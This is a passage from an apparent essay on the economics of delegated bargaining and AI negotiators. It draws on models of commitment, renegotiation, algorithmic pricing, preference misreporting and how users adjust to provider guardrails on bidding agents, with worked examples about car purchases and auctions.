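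A representative may also sincerely hold the tougher view. In Harstad's model, a delegate who values the railway a million less than the district does would prefer no railway to an expensive one. Constituents can plead for a compromise, but that doesn't change what the delegate wants. A car buyer's agent has no such conviction about $8,500, and if the buyer types $9,000, it will use that figure instead.

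Human delegates can also expose themselves to a penalty for conceding. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, gives the examples of a union leader who may lose the job by accepting less than the announced demand, and a president whose re-election becomes harder after publicly backing down. *Commitment Tactics* (2009) quotes Schelling's example of union officials who mean to insist on $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60. They stir up the members before the talks begin, so that accepting $1.60 would look like failure. Software has no job to lose, so any such penalty has to fall on its principal. A company that has announced its terms to the whole industry might suffer one, but a private car buyer has no audience to react to a concession.

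### What is left of a contract that can be rewritten

Economists first studied this problem with human delegates, whose contracts can be renegotiated. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. The contract might oblige the firm to produce so much after the rival enters that the rival would lose money. But if the rival enters anyway, the firm and its workers can both gain by cancelling the contract. When the firm and its workers have the same information, the rival can foresee that they will cancel, so the contract does not deter it.

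Any tough contract works by making the delegate harm the principal in a situation that is never supposed to arise. If that situation does arise, both benefit from changing the contract. When they can do so instantly and for free, and everyone has the same information, delegation achieves only what the principal could have credibly achieved in person.

The user of an AI negotiator seems to be in an even weaker position, because the AI normally accepts whatever limit the user enters. Workers, by contrast, have to agree to a new contract, and they may hold out for a better share or distrust the firm's motives.

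Distrust can help a commitment survive renegotiation. Dewatripont finds that if the firm or its workers have private information, the excessive output can survive, because the two sides may no longer both accept a proposal to reduce it. Something similar could happen inside a company if a purchasing manager asks head office to raise an AI negotiator's limit, saying that the supplier will not go lower. Head office can't tell whether this is true or whether the manager just wants to finish the job, so it may refuse even when the request is justified. A supplier who understands this suspicion then has some reason to take the limit seriously. The same effect doesn't help a person buying a car alone, who has no one else's request to distrust. *Commitment without Reputation* extends the analysis to a wider class of games with private information. It finds that in two-stage games with visible contracts,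 the player who moves second gets the best payoff available from any strategy that would survive renegotiation.

Delay can also protect a contract from renegotiation. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* (Bester and Sákovics, 2000) models a seller who can bargain in person or send an intermediary, who can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate its own contract. Renegotiating takes time, so part of the commitment survives. The seller always gains from delegating if everyone is patient enough. This is a little surprising, since patient people should mind the interruption less. A likely explanation is that the division in drawn-out bargaining depends on how much delay hurts one side relative to the other, so a small extra delay still matters when all delays do little harm.

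In the model, the gains shrink when buyers and sellers can find new partners more efficiently. These gains look harder to get with an AI negotiator, because its settings can be changed in moments and a service that contacts many dealers at once makes it easy to look elsewhere.

### Paying to back down

A commitment can be impossible to break, freely breakable, or breakable at some cost. Muthoo (1992), in *Revocable Commitment and Sequential Bargaining*, used this cost to connect two standard models: John Nash's, in which each side makes one demand and cannot change it, and Ariel Rubinstein's, in which the two sides take turns making offers and can change them freely. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, showed that a bargainer's share rises with their marginal cost of revoking a commitment, meaning the extra cost of conceding a little more.

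Dutta works out a simple version that fits the car sale. The buyer and the dealer each announce how much of the $2,000 joint gain they want. If the demands add up to more than $2,000, each side decides whether to stick to its demand or accept what the other has left. If both stick, there is an impasse. A side that gives in incurs a penalty for every dollar it concedes, *k*₁ for the buyer and *k*₂ for the dealer. In equilibrium, the buyer's share of the gain lies between *k*₁/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) and (1 + *k*₁)/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂).

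| Buyer's penalty per dollar conceded | Dealer's penalty per dollar conceded | Buyer's gain, out of $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.10 | $167 to $1,833 |
| $0.10 | $1 | $95 to $1,048 |
| $1 | $1 | $667 to $1,333 |
| $3 | $1 | $1,200 to $1,600 |
| $10 | $10 | $952 to $1,048 |

A buyer with a higher penalty than the dealer does better, as Muthoo also found. When both penalties are high and equal, the split is close to even. When both are low, as they might be for two principals who can edit their agents' settings at will, almost any division is consistent with the theory.

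Even with penalties, an extreme demand can backfire. Suppose each side loses $1 for every dollar it concedes, and the buyer demands $1,800. The dealer could accept the remaining $200. But if the dealer demands $700 instead, the two demands exceed the amount available by $500. Giving in would now bring the dealer $200 minus a $500 penalty, so the dealer will certainly refuse. The buyer has made the dealer's demand credible by leaving the dealer so little, and now gives in because $1,300 minus $500 is better than nothing.

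People seem reluctant to set penalties large enough to make their demands fully credible. In an experiment in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders named the lowest offer they would accept and chose how much they would lose by accepting less. Someone who demands at least 5 and would lose 3 by backing down will still accept 4, because a net gain of 1 is better than nothing. Fewer than 40% of responders chose a large enough penalty, even though proposers tended to offer more to those who did.

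In another experiment, commitments could not be revoked, and people were still fairly moderate. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing. A responder who could commit first should have demanded 10 euros, leaving the proposer no better off than without a deal. Most committed to roughly half. When both players could commit, responders stayed even closer to half, and in the later rounds almost no money was lost to disagreement. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this mainly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. It isn't known whether people would be equally restrained when typing a limit into software.

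### Toughness on trial

Easy revision also makes toughness less risky. If the two limits in the car sale are $8,500 and $9,500 and neither can change, the principals lose the whole $2,000. If they can change them, the deal is still available. Whoever gives in first gains $500 and the other gains $1,500, so each has a reason to wait, although waiting is costly. In the symmetric equilibrium, each is indifferent between giving in at once and holding out a little longer, so each expects to gain only $500. Delay consumes the other $1,000 on average. Lowering the daily cost of waiting doesn't help, because both sides then wait longer.

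Changes between negotiations have a different effect because they let a principal learn whether toughness works. Suppose a taxi company buys 100 used cars a year, each worth $10,000 to it, and dealers always open at $9,500. If the company accepts, it gains $500 per car. If its agent insists on $8,500, the company gains $1,500 when the dealer agrees and nothing when the dealer walks away, so insisting is worthwhile only if more than a third of dealers agree. The company thinks there is a 25% chance that 60% of dealers would agree and a 75% chance that only 20% would. Compared with accepting, insisting would gain it an average of $400 more per car if 60% agreed and $200 less if 20% did. Its expected gain from insisting is therefore $50 per car lower, so a company that had to fix its policy for the year should accept the opening price.

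But suppose the company can change the setting after ten cars, and ten are enough to show whether insisting works. The trial costs $500 on average. There is a one-in-four chance that insisting works, in which case the company earns an extra $400 on each of the remaining ninety cars. The expected gain from those cars is $9,000, so the company should try a tough configuration even though it will probably fail.

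Voters risk more when they experiment. A bad setting may lose the taxi company a few cars, but if a stubborn representative turns out to be a mistake, the district may have to live with it for years and across many negotiations.

A company that tests settings this way may also be tempted to tighten them after each success. Suppose a buyer and a seller of identical cars start with honest limits of $10,000 and $8,000, and their agents split the difference. After every deal, the buyer lowers the limit by $100 and the seller raises it by $100. After every impasse, each moves the limit back by $100. The first eleven cars all sell for $9,000, because the two changes cancel out. The buyer's limit then drops to $8,900 and the seller's rises to $9,100, so the twelfth negotiation fails. Both principals move back $100 and the thirteenth succeeds, but from then on every second negotiation fails, and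 neither principal ever gets a better price. A more careful rule would stop earlier, but a principal who sees only a run of completed deals can easily conclude that there is room to push harder.

A service could let users change the settings between negotiations but not during one, if it had a technical lock that the other side could verify. This gives the strongest incentive to be tough, because the limit holds throughout the negotiation and the user can still correct a mistake before the next purchase. If users can edit at any time, as with CarEdge, they risk just as little by experimenting, but their experiments are much less likely to succeed because dealers have learned to wait for them to change the settings.

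### Retailers that change prices at different speeds

Being able to change a price quickly is not always an advantage, partly because it matters how quickly the other side can change its own. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded the hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019, about 3.6 million observations. Two could change prices within the hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week.

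The fastest retailers responded to the slow ones. When a weekly retailer changed a product's price, the two fastest changed their own prices for that product 13% and 34% more often than average over the next three days. The fastest retailer also had the lowest prices. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

Brown and MacKay explain the pattern with a model in which each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and production costs nothing.

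| Speeds | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| One firm can respond halfway through the period | Slow 1.20, fast 1.10 | Slow 1.08, fast 1.21 |
| One firm can respond at once | Slow 1.50, fast 1.25 | Slow 1.13, fast 1.56 |

A slow firm gains little by cutting its price, because the fast firm will soon cut its price too. The slow firm therefore charges more, and the fast firm can also charge more while still undercutting it. The advantage disappears if the slow firm catches up. When both firms are fast, each earns a profit of 1, and either would give up as much as 8% of that to become slower, although its rival would benefit even more. Being slow is valuable in this model because it makes a high price believable.

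Brown and MacKay estimate that pricing algorithms raised average prices across the five retailers by 5%, compared with a market in which everyone sets prices at the same time. The estimate relies on their model of demand, and they acknowledge that the retailers' customers may differ in ways that also affect prices. They tested whether shipping and distribution costs explained the gap and found they were not the main reason.

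The slow retailer commits to a high price, which is gentle towards its rival, whereas a buyer in a negotiation whose limit is slow to change commits to a low price, which is tough on the dealer. In both cases, what matters is speed relative to the other side. A limit that the buyer can change only once a day is a firm commitment if the dealer has to sell by tonight, but a weak one if the dealer can wait until next week.

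Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, distinguish how fast an algorithm reacts from how often its owner rewrites its rules. Their example again has two firms selling similar products. One uses an algorithm, and the other chooses the price that earns it the most in the current period.

| How the algorithm works | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|
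| Reacts no faster, owner can always rewrite it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reacts no faster, rule is permanent | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Reacts instantly, owner can always rewrite it | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Reacts instantly, rule is permanent | 1.93 | 2.15 |

In the last case, the algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and undercuts the rival at any other price. The rival complies because no other price would earn it more. The algorithmic firm makes a profit of 1.21, compared with 0.75 when neither firm has an advantage and 1.00 if the two firms colluded.

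The rule has to be permanent because the owner would gain by breaking it. With the rival charging 2.15, the algorithmic firm could cut its price to about 1.38 and earn about 1.43 instead of 1.21. If the firm were free to do so, the rival would expect the cut and would not charge 2.15. The car buyer is tempted to raise the limit for the same reason, except that the firm's owner would be departing from a high price rather than a low one.

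An algorithm is most effective when it reacts quickly but its owner rarely rewrites it. Brown and MacKay note that companies selling pricing software advertise its fast reactions and also tell customers that they can "set it and forget it". An elected negotiator has something of both qualities, since they can answer an offer across the table and their mandate lasts for years. A consumer's AI negotiator answers faster, but its mandate may last only until the consumer next opens the app. A large company may be better placed if it needs approval from its purchasing, finance and legal departments before it can change what its agents will accept. A supplier who knows how long those approvals take has good reason to believe that the company's limit is firm.

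## What follows from agents that are cheap to deploy and finely adjustable?

People who pay for a human negotiator usually have a reason, and the other side can try to guess it. A buyer who opens an AI negotiator on a phone may only want to avoid an awkward conversation. The low price of AI negotiators therefore lets more people delegate, and it also changes what the other side can infer when someone does.

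### What a fee can reveal

The ultimatum game that Koçkesen and Ok used to study hidden contracts also shows how a delegate's fee can signal toughness. Its payoffs are as follows.

| Offer | If the responder accepts | If the responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Proposer gets $5, responder $1 | Both get nothing |
| High | Proposer gets $1, responder $5 | Both get nothing |

A responder who plays in person will accept the low offer of $1, so the proposer makes it. The responder could instead hire a delegate on one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either offer. The proposer can see that there is a delegate but not which contract it has.

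A proposer who meets a delegate should make the high offer only if the chance of a tough contract is at least 80%. At 80%, a low offer earns $5 one time in five, or $1 on average, the same as a high offer.

The fee could make the proposer that confident. Suppose a delegate costs $2 in total. A responder who hires a weak delegate and gets the low offer loses $1, but would have gained $1 by playing in person. Hiring makes sense only for someone who expects the high offer, and the proposer has no reason to make it unless delegates are nearly always tough. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that a proposer who meets a delegate should assume it is tough, because nobody would pay for a delegate who acts just as they would. The argument works for any total cost below $4, the difference between the two offers to the responder.

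Only the responder can gain from using a delegate here, because the proposer already expects $5 and can't get more. Similarly, when two firms choose their output in turn, the follower can usually gain from using a delegate, but the leader can't.

The proposer could instead treat the delegate's appearance as a mistake that gives no information about the contract. In that case the low offer may still be best, and hiring a delegate isn't worthwhile. Koçkesen and Ok find this reading less plausible because hiring someone takes time, effort and money, so people rarely do it by mistake. Game theorists use the term forward induction for treating such a choice as deliberate and drawing conclusions from it. Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that an earlier experiment on forward induction gave mixed results.

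In Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment, proposers expected hidden delegates to be soft, which seems to contradict the theory. But Koçkesen and Ok point out that the players with delegates could not choose to play in person. Proposers therefore could learn nothing from the use of a delegate.

### When delegation is nearly free

In the theory, a delegate is useful only for strategic reasons. Koçkesen and Ok note in a footnote that a responder who could earn enough elsewhere in the meantime would delegate for non-strategic reasons, but they assume this away to keep the problem interesting. With AI negotiators, delegating for non-strategic reasons may be the usual case.

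Suppose an AI agent costs 5 cents and saves the responder 50 cents' worth of time. Even if the agent accepts the low offer, the responder is left with $1.45, compared with $1 in person. Everyone therefore has a reason to use an agent, whatever offer they expect. If 90 out of 100 users let it accept anything and 10 make it tough, a low offer earns the proposer $4.50 on average and a high offer earns $1, so the proposer makes the low offer and the ten tough users get nothing. The high offer is worthwhile only if there are at least four tough users for each one who only wants convenience.

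Car buyers face the same problem. Suppose a buyer values the time and trouble of negotiating at $200. Someone who pays $999 for a human concierge must expect to save at least $799 on the car, and a dealer who knows about the fee can infer that. Someone who pays $49.99 for an AI negotiator need not expect to save anything on the car. Even with the larger fee, the dealer can't tell whether the buyer is paying for the concierge's refusal to compromise or for knowledge of the market.

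A low price can also weaken the commitment. In the ultimatum game, a responder whose delegate is about to refuse the low offer would gain $1 by rewriting the contract. Koçkesen and Ok note that the commitment can survive if a new contract costs as much as the original and that cost is at least $1. A 5-cent agent doesn't meet this condition, though something other than its price could still make the settings hard to change.

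### Small deals and many experiments

Cost also determines which deals are worth being tough about. In the ultimatum game, a successful tough delegate gains the responder $4 of the $6 at stake, or two thirds. At the same rate, a negotiator who costs $400 is worth hiring only if more than $600 is at stake, while an agent that costs $3 pays for itself once the stakes exceed $4.50. Software is therefore worth using in deals too small to justify a professional negotiator, such as disputing a cleaning charge with a landlord or selling a bicycle.

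This effect works against the loss of the signal. Because agents cost little to deploy, people can use tough ones in many more negotiations, but they get the two-thirds gain only if the other side gives way. A stranger buying a bicycle has no reason to think that the seller's agent is tough, and may buy another bicycle instead. The effect should be stronger in small, recurring deals, such as a landlord's with many tenants, because the tenants' agents can learn from each other's results and the landlord may save a little on each of hundreds of disputes.

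Trying out settings is also cheap. Dube tested how 25 language models bid in auctions by sending each one the same request with 25 different values for the item, for a total of 625 requests. Someone with an AI negotiator could run similar tests before meeting a dealer to find out how the agent reacts to each limit or instruction, whereas a district can't put different versions of a candidate through practice negotiations.

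Tests like these show how one's own agent behaves, but only real negotiations show how dealers respond, and their results depend partly on luck. The taxi company from earlier can gain $500 per car by accepting every dealer's opening price, or $1,500 by insisting on $8,500 if the dealer agrees. If only 20% of dealers would agree, insisting earns $300 per car on average, less than the $500 from accepting. But if the company tries insisting on ten cars, there is still a 12% chance that four or more dealers will agree, which would make insisting look better.

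A larger company might try twenty different limits close to $8,500, on ten cars each. If the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one limit will look better than accepting the opening price, even though all twenty are worse on average. This error favours toughness because tough settings have more variable results, while accepting always earns $500 and so can't look better than it is. The company can guard against the error by testing the winning limit on another ten cars, where it has only a 12% chance of looking better again.

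### Choosing traits separately

In Harstad's model, districts can choose a delegate with exactly the bias they want, but real voters have to choose from the people who stand, and they can't pick each trait separately. Suppose a district wants a delegate who is stubborn about its share of the cost of a railway but flexible about the route. Stubbornness on cost is worth $3 million to the district, and flexibility on the route is worth $4 million because it avoids a deadlock. The only two candidates are one who is stubborn about everything and one who is flexible about everything. The district does better with the flexible candidate, but it gives up the $3 million.

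Someone configuring an AI negotiator can make it stubborn on cost and flexible on the route. In this example, that makes the delegate tougher on cost than the one the voters would elect. If stubbornness on cost had been worth $5 million, the district would have elected the stubborn candidate, and setting the two traits separately would have made the delegate softer on the route. Fine control therefore has no fixed effect on overall toughness. It lets a principal be tough where toughness helps and compromise elsewhere, which can make a deal with several issues easier to reach.

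Fine adjustment can also remove side effects that used to discourage toughness. A stubborn person may be unpleasant, and a supplier may be more likely to walk away over an insult than over the price. An AI negotiator can refuse $9,000 as politely as it would accept it. Its patience can also be set separately, as in Liang and Xu's experiments.

### When misstating preferences does no harm

Because the agent has so many settings, a principal can misstate both its limit and how much it values everything under discussion. Economists studied this kind of misreporting long before AI negotiators existed, usually by asking what happens when a rule picks the agreement based on the preferences two people report.

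The best-known rule, John Nash's, picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, measured in the utility each side reports. Utility is a number that reflects how much someone values an outcome, including their attitude to risk. A risk-averse person prefers $1,000 for certain to an even chance of $2,000 or nothing, while a risk-neutral person values the two equally.

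Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, describes the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiating a tariff on the Union's exports. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one, but both prefer any tariff to a breakdown. Each can claim to be risk-neutral, with utility proportional to its share of the possible gain, or risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of that share. Nash's rule then gives these tariffs, on a scale from 0 to 100%.

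| | Union claims to be risk-neutral | Union claims to be risk-averse |
|---|---|---|
| Country claims to be risk-neutral | 50% | 67% |
| Country claims to be risk-averse | 33% | 50% |

A risk-averse side gets a smaller share under this rule. That side gets most of its utility from the first part of a concession, so the product grows faster if the rest goes to the other side. Each side therefore does better by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the other claims. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved this for two people dividing a single good. Each does best by reporting the least risk-averse preferences that the rule allows, and the result is an equal split.

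If both sides are equally risk-averse, their lies cancel out and the tariff is the same as with honest reports. If only the country is risk-averse, lying raises the tariff from 33% to 50%, which leaves the Union worse off but doesn't prevent a deal. A risk-neutral side has no room to exaggerate, so the distortion favours the more cautious side.

This reassuring result depends on limiting how bold people can claim to be. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, also lets people claim to like risk, and then no single claim is best whatever the other side does. In one example, two people divide a stock of goods and only one is risk-averse. Nash's rule gives the risk-averse person a third of the stock if both are honest, and half if neither can claim to be bolder than risk-neutral. Without that restriction, any share between a quarter and a half can be an equilibrium.

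It now matters who commits to a claim first. The risk-averse person can secure half of the goods by committing first, but gets only a quarter if the other person does so. The two can also make claims so bold that no compromise is possible. In Gómez's model, the winner of a coin toss then gets everything, though both would have preferred, for instance, a 40–60 split. A provider that offers a boldness setting therefore affects the outcome by choosing its maximum. If the maximum is risk-neutral, everyone can select it without causing a breakdown, at least under Nash's rule. If it is higher, users again compete to commit first.

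*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) extended the analysis to several goods, where people can also lie about which goods they prefer. Suppose two siblings are dividing 12 apples and 12 pears. If each started with six apples and six pears and could trade one apple for one pear, the older would swap two pears for two apples, ending up with eight apples and four pears. The younger has the opposite tastes and would gladly make that swap. Economists call this outcome an equal-income competitive equilibrium because the siblings start with equal budgets and trade at a rate that suits both.

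Sobel showed that such a division is also an equilibrium of the lying game, for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. Each sibling falsely claims to like apples and pears equally. Given the younger sibling's claim, Nash's rule gives the younger at least half of the pieces whatever the older claims, so the older can get no more than 12. The best 12 pieces for the older sibling are eight apples and four pears. The younger is in the same position, so neither gains by changing their claim. The two claims leave many divisions tied, so the players in Sobel's game also say how they want to break ties. In this example, honest reports would have led to the same division.

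Sobel (1998), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, found a similar result for any number of people under a different rule. But Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that although some equilibria have good properties, manipulation can lead to an outcome that everyone would like to change.

In the harmless cases, there is certainly something worth dividing, and the rule produces an agreement from almost any pair of claims. Neither is true of a car sale, where a buyer who gives a false limit can make it look as though no deal is possible.

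### Private limits and lost deals

Chatterjee and Samuelson studied that problem in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A buyer and a seller each submit a sealed offer, and the two offers determine the price the same way the delegates' limits do in the car example. Unlike in that example, neither side knows what the car is worth to the other.

Suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4.

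The buyer's formula comes from weighing a better price against a lower chance of a deal. If sellers follow their formula, their asking prices are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer who offers *b* has a 3(*b* − 1/4)/2 chance of a deal, and pays 3*b*/4 + 1/16 on average if there is one. The expected gain is

3/2 × (*b* − 1/4) × (*v* − 3*b*/4 − 1/16),

and it is highest when *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The same calculation for the seller gives the other formula. (For buyers with values below 1/4, the formula gives an offer above what the car is worth to them. This does no harm, because no seller asks for so little.)

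The offers meet only if 2*v*/3 + 1/12 is at least 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so *v* must exceed *c* by at least 1/4. If the scale runs from $8,000 to $10,000, the car has to be worth at least $500 more to the buyer than to the seller.

| Worth to buyer | Worth to seller | Buyer's offer | Seller's asking price | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $9,500 | $8,500 | $9,000 |
| $9,800 | $8,200 | $9,367 | $8,633 | $9,000 |
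| $9,600 | $9,000 | $9,233 | $9,167 | $9,200 |
| $9,200 | $8,800 | $8,967 | $9,033 | No deal |

In the last row, the two sides lose a $400 gain because their offers are $67 apart. Seven of every sixteen worthwhile deals fail like this, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the remaining deals still produce 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%.

The buyer has this motive to shade a limit even if the seller never sees it in advance, because the buyer's own offer helps set the price. Lowering the offer by a dollar saves the buyer 50 cents whenever there is still a deal. This is consistent with Katz's result about hidden contracts, because a buyer who submitted the offer in person would shade it by the same amount. The shading is ordinary self-interested bidding, and the buyer gains nothing by making the agent any tougher than that.

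A better set of rules would not solve the problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no workable procedure can secure every worthwhile deal when both values are private and the two sides play an equilibrium (reviewed in Crawford 2015, *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*). When values are spread evenly, as in this example, sealed offers already do as well as any procedure can.

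People new to such a game may do worse than the equilibrium. Crawford models traders who think only one or two steps ahead. One-step traders expect the other side's offer to be equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. This is too optimistic, because real sellers never ask for less than 1/4, so one-step traders bid too aggressively. Two-step traders expect to meet one-step traders, so they bid less aggressively. When values are spread evenly, their offers are as follows.

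| How both sides think | Buyer's offer | Gap needed for a deal | Share of possible gains kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 2*v*/3 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Equilibrium | 2*v*/3 + 1/12 | 1/4 | 84% |
| Two steps | 2*v*/3 + 1/9 | 1/6 | 93% |
| Honest | *v* | 0 | 100% |

Someone setting a limit in an AI negotiator for the first time could easily be a one-step thinker. In that case, mistaken expectations about the other side matter more than the precision of the control, which is not worth much in itself. A buyer who values the car at $9,800 should offer $9,367, which gains $423 on average. Rounding the offer to $9,500 reduces that gain by only about $10.

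### Describing oneself to one's own agent

A buyer also has to know what the agent will do with the value they give it. One agent might submit that value as its offer, while another might treat it as the buyer's true value and work out the best offer from it. The two agents get very different results against Chatterjee and Samuelson's sellers for a buyer who values the car at $9,800.

| Agent | Buyer states | Agent offers | Chance of a deal | Average gain |
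|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits the stated value | $9,800 | $9,800 | 98% | $317 |
| Submits the stated value | $9,367 | $9,367 | 65% | $423 |
| Works out the best offer | $9,800 | $9,367 | 65% | $423 |
| Works out the best offer | $9,367 | $9,078 | 43% | $376 |

A buyer gains $106 by stating a false value to an agent that only passes the number on, but loses $47 by stating the same false value to an agent that already bids well, because the buyer and the agent have then both lowered the offer. A buyer who doesn't know which kind of agent they have may be too tough by accident.

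Dube's theory generalises this comparison. The agent's regret here is the difference between the best result the user could have steered it to and the result of an honest description. Dube proves that this regret equals the most a user can gain by misdescribing themselves to their own agent, since the description is the user's only means of steering. The agent that passes the number on has a regret of $106, and the one that works out the best offer has none.

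An agent can play badly and still give its user no reason to lie, if no description would steer it to play better. An agent that offers $8,000 whatever its user says is useless, for example, but the user gains nothing by lying to it.

The result has an awkward consequence for guardrails, the limits that providers put on what their agents do. According to Dube, a guardrail cannot have all three of these properties:

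- An honest description no longer leads to the user's best action.
- Honesty is still the user's best policy.
- Some description still leads to the user's best action.

If the best action is still available but honesty doesn't lead to it, the user gains by finding the false description that does.

Dube's auction tests show how large the exaggeration can be. Each model bid for a client against one competitor, whose bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The winner paid its own bid, so the best bid was half the client's value. Dube applied a cap that left bids up to 40 unchanged but counted only 40% of any amount above that, and did not tell the models about it. For a client who values the item at 200, the best bid is 100, but the cap reduces it to 64. Claiming a value of 380 brings the bid back to 100 and raises the client's average gain from 29 to 33.

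The most profitable claim averaged 1.2 to 1.8 times the true value, depending on the model. Dube repeated the test with one model from each of the five providers, using an auction where honest bidding would be best without a cap. Exaggerating was still profitable, and in that auction the incentive to do it came only from the cap.

Other kinds of guardrail worked better. A hard cap at 40 removed any reason to lie, because the agent could not bid higher whatever the client claimed, but clients lost the gains from higher bids. Dube also gave five models a short list of permitted bids that included the best one. Four chose it when the client was honest, so those clients had nothing to gain by lying. Explaining the cap to the models was less reliable. Two of the five adjusted well, but the other three miscalculated and overcorrected, which gave their clients more to gain from lying than before.

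Dube designed these caps for the experiment, so the results don't show how often providers' own guardrails have this effect. The tests used auctions, and Dube leaves bargaining to future work. It is also not known whether the outcome is stable when all users exaggerate at once, because the theory holds the other agents' behaviour fixed.

In a negotiation, a user who compensates for a guardrail could easily end up with an agent that is tougher than they want. Suppose a provider wants its agents to seem reasonable, so it doesn't let them open with an offer more than 10% below the user's limit. A buyer who would pay up to $10,000 but wants to open at $8,000 can get around this by telling the agent that their limit is $8,889. The agent then opens at $8,000, but it also walks away from a dealer who won't go below $9,000, even though the buyer would have paid that.

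## What changes when each person chooses alone rather than by majority vote?

A car buyer who sets an AI negotiator's price limit too low may lose the car, but a voter who backs a candidate too stubborn to make a deal usually changes nothing, because the election would have gone the same way without that vote. The buyer is decisive, meaning that their choice settles the outcome, and the voter almost never is. Harstad's model omits this difference, but other economists think it can change what kind of delegate people choose.

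### Two groups choose leaders who may fight

Hamlin and Jennings, in *Leadership and Conflict* (2007), imagine people spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 according to the policy each wants, and split into a left group and a right group. Each group elects one of its members as leader, and each leader then decides whether to compromise or fight.

If both leaders compromise, the policy is an average of their preferred policies, weighted by the size of their groups. If both fight, the policy is the same, but each side also suffers a loss of *v*. If only one fights, that leader suffers the loss *v* and gets exactly the policy they want. The table gives each leader's total loss, with leader 1's first. The left group's share of the population is *k*, which is at least half, and *L* is the distance between the leaders.

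| | Leader 2 compromises | Leader 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 compromises | (1 − *k*)*L*, *kL* | *L*, *v* |
| Leader 1 fights | *v*, *L* | (1 − *k*)*L* + *v*, *kL* + *v* |

Suppose the groups are equal, the leaders stand at 0 and 1, and a leader who fights loses 0.3 from the fighting itself. If the other leader compromises, a leader loses 0.5 by compromising and 0.3 by fighting. If the other leader fights, a leader loses 1 by compromising and 0.8 by fighting. So both fight and each loses 0.8, although each would have lost only 0.5 if both had compromised. In general, fighting is the best choice for both leaders, whatever the other does, when (1 − *k*)*L* is greater than *v*. This is most likely when the leaders are far apart, the groups are about equal and the loss from fighting is small.

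The model fits a strike better than a failed car sale, because a strike often ends with terms the two sides could have agreed on at the start, whereas a buyer who walks away doesn't get the car.

Hamlin and Jennings first assume that voters choose instrumentally, to affect the result. The median member of the left group is at 0.25 and that of the right group at 0.75. If the loss from fighting is 0.1, leaders at 0.4 and 0.6 are just close enough to compromise, but neither group wants to keep a leader that moderate.

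| Leaders | What they do | Policy | Left median's loss | Right median's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Compromise | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0.6 | Fight | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 and 1 | Fight | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0 and 1 | Fight | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Each group does better with an extremist, whichever leader the other group picks. But when both groups pick extremists, neither gains an advantage, and the fight leaves both worse off.

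When fighting costs more, the same kind of calculation makes voters cautious. Suppose fighting costs 0.4 and the right group has chosen a leader at 1. If the left group chooses a leader at 0, the two leaders will fight and the left group's median member will lose 0.65. If it chooses a leader at 0.2, the leaders will compromise and that member will lose only 0.35.

A much stronger group may also prefer a moderate. If the left group has 80% of the population, its median member is at 0.4. A leader at 0.25 who compromises with a leader at 1 produces a policy of exactly 0.4, and a more extreme leader would pull the policy below 0.4. According to Hamlin and Jennings, this happens once one group is more than twice as strong as the other, provided the leaders are sure to compromise.

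Jennings, in *Intra-Group Competition and Inter-Group Conflict* (2008), uses the case of equal groups to compare instrumental voters with two other kinds.

| How each group chooses its leader | When the leaders fight |
|---|---|
| Voters calculate the result | Always if fighting costs less than 1/6, possibly if it costs up to 1/4 |
| The median member picks someone like themselves | If fighting costs less than 1/4 |
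| Voters back extremists because it feels good | If fighting costs less than 1/2 |

Calculating voters send extremists when fighting is cheap, but they also avoid the most expensive fights.

### The price of a satisfying vote

Voters in the last row choose expressively, for the satisfaction of backing someone. Hamlin and Jennings compare this to cheering and argue that it is reasonable in a large election, because one person's vote hardly affects the result.

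Their rule multiplies the instrumental benefit of a candidate by *h*, the voter's chance of being decisive, and adds the expressive benefit. Voters get the expressive benefit whoever wins, so *h* does not reduce it.

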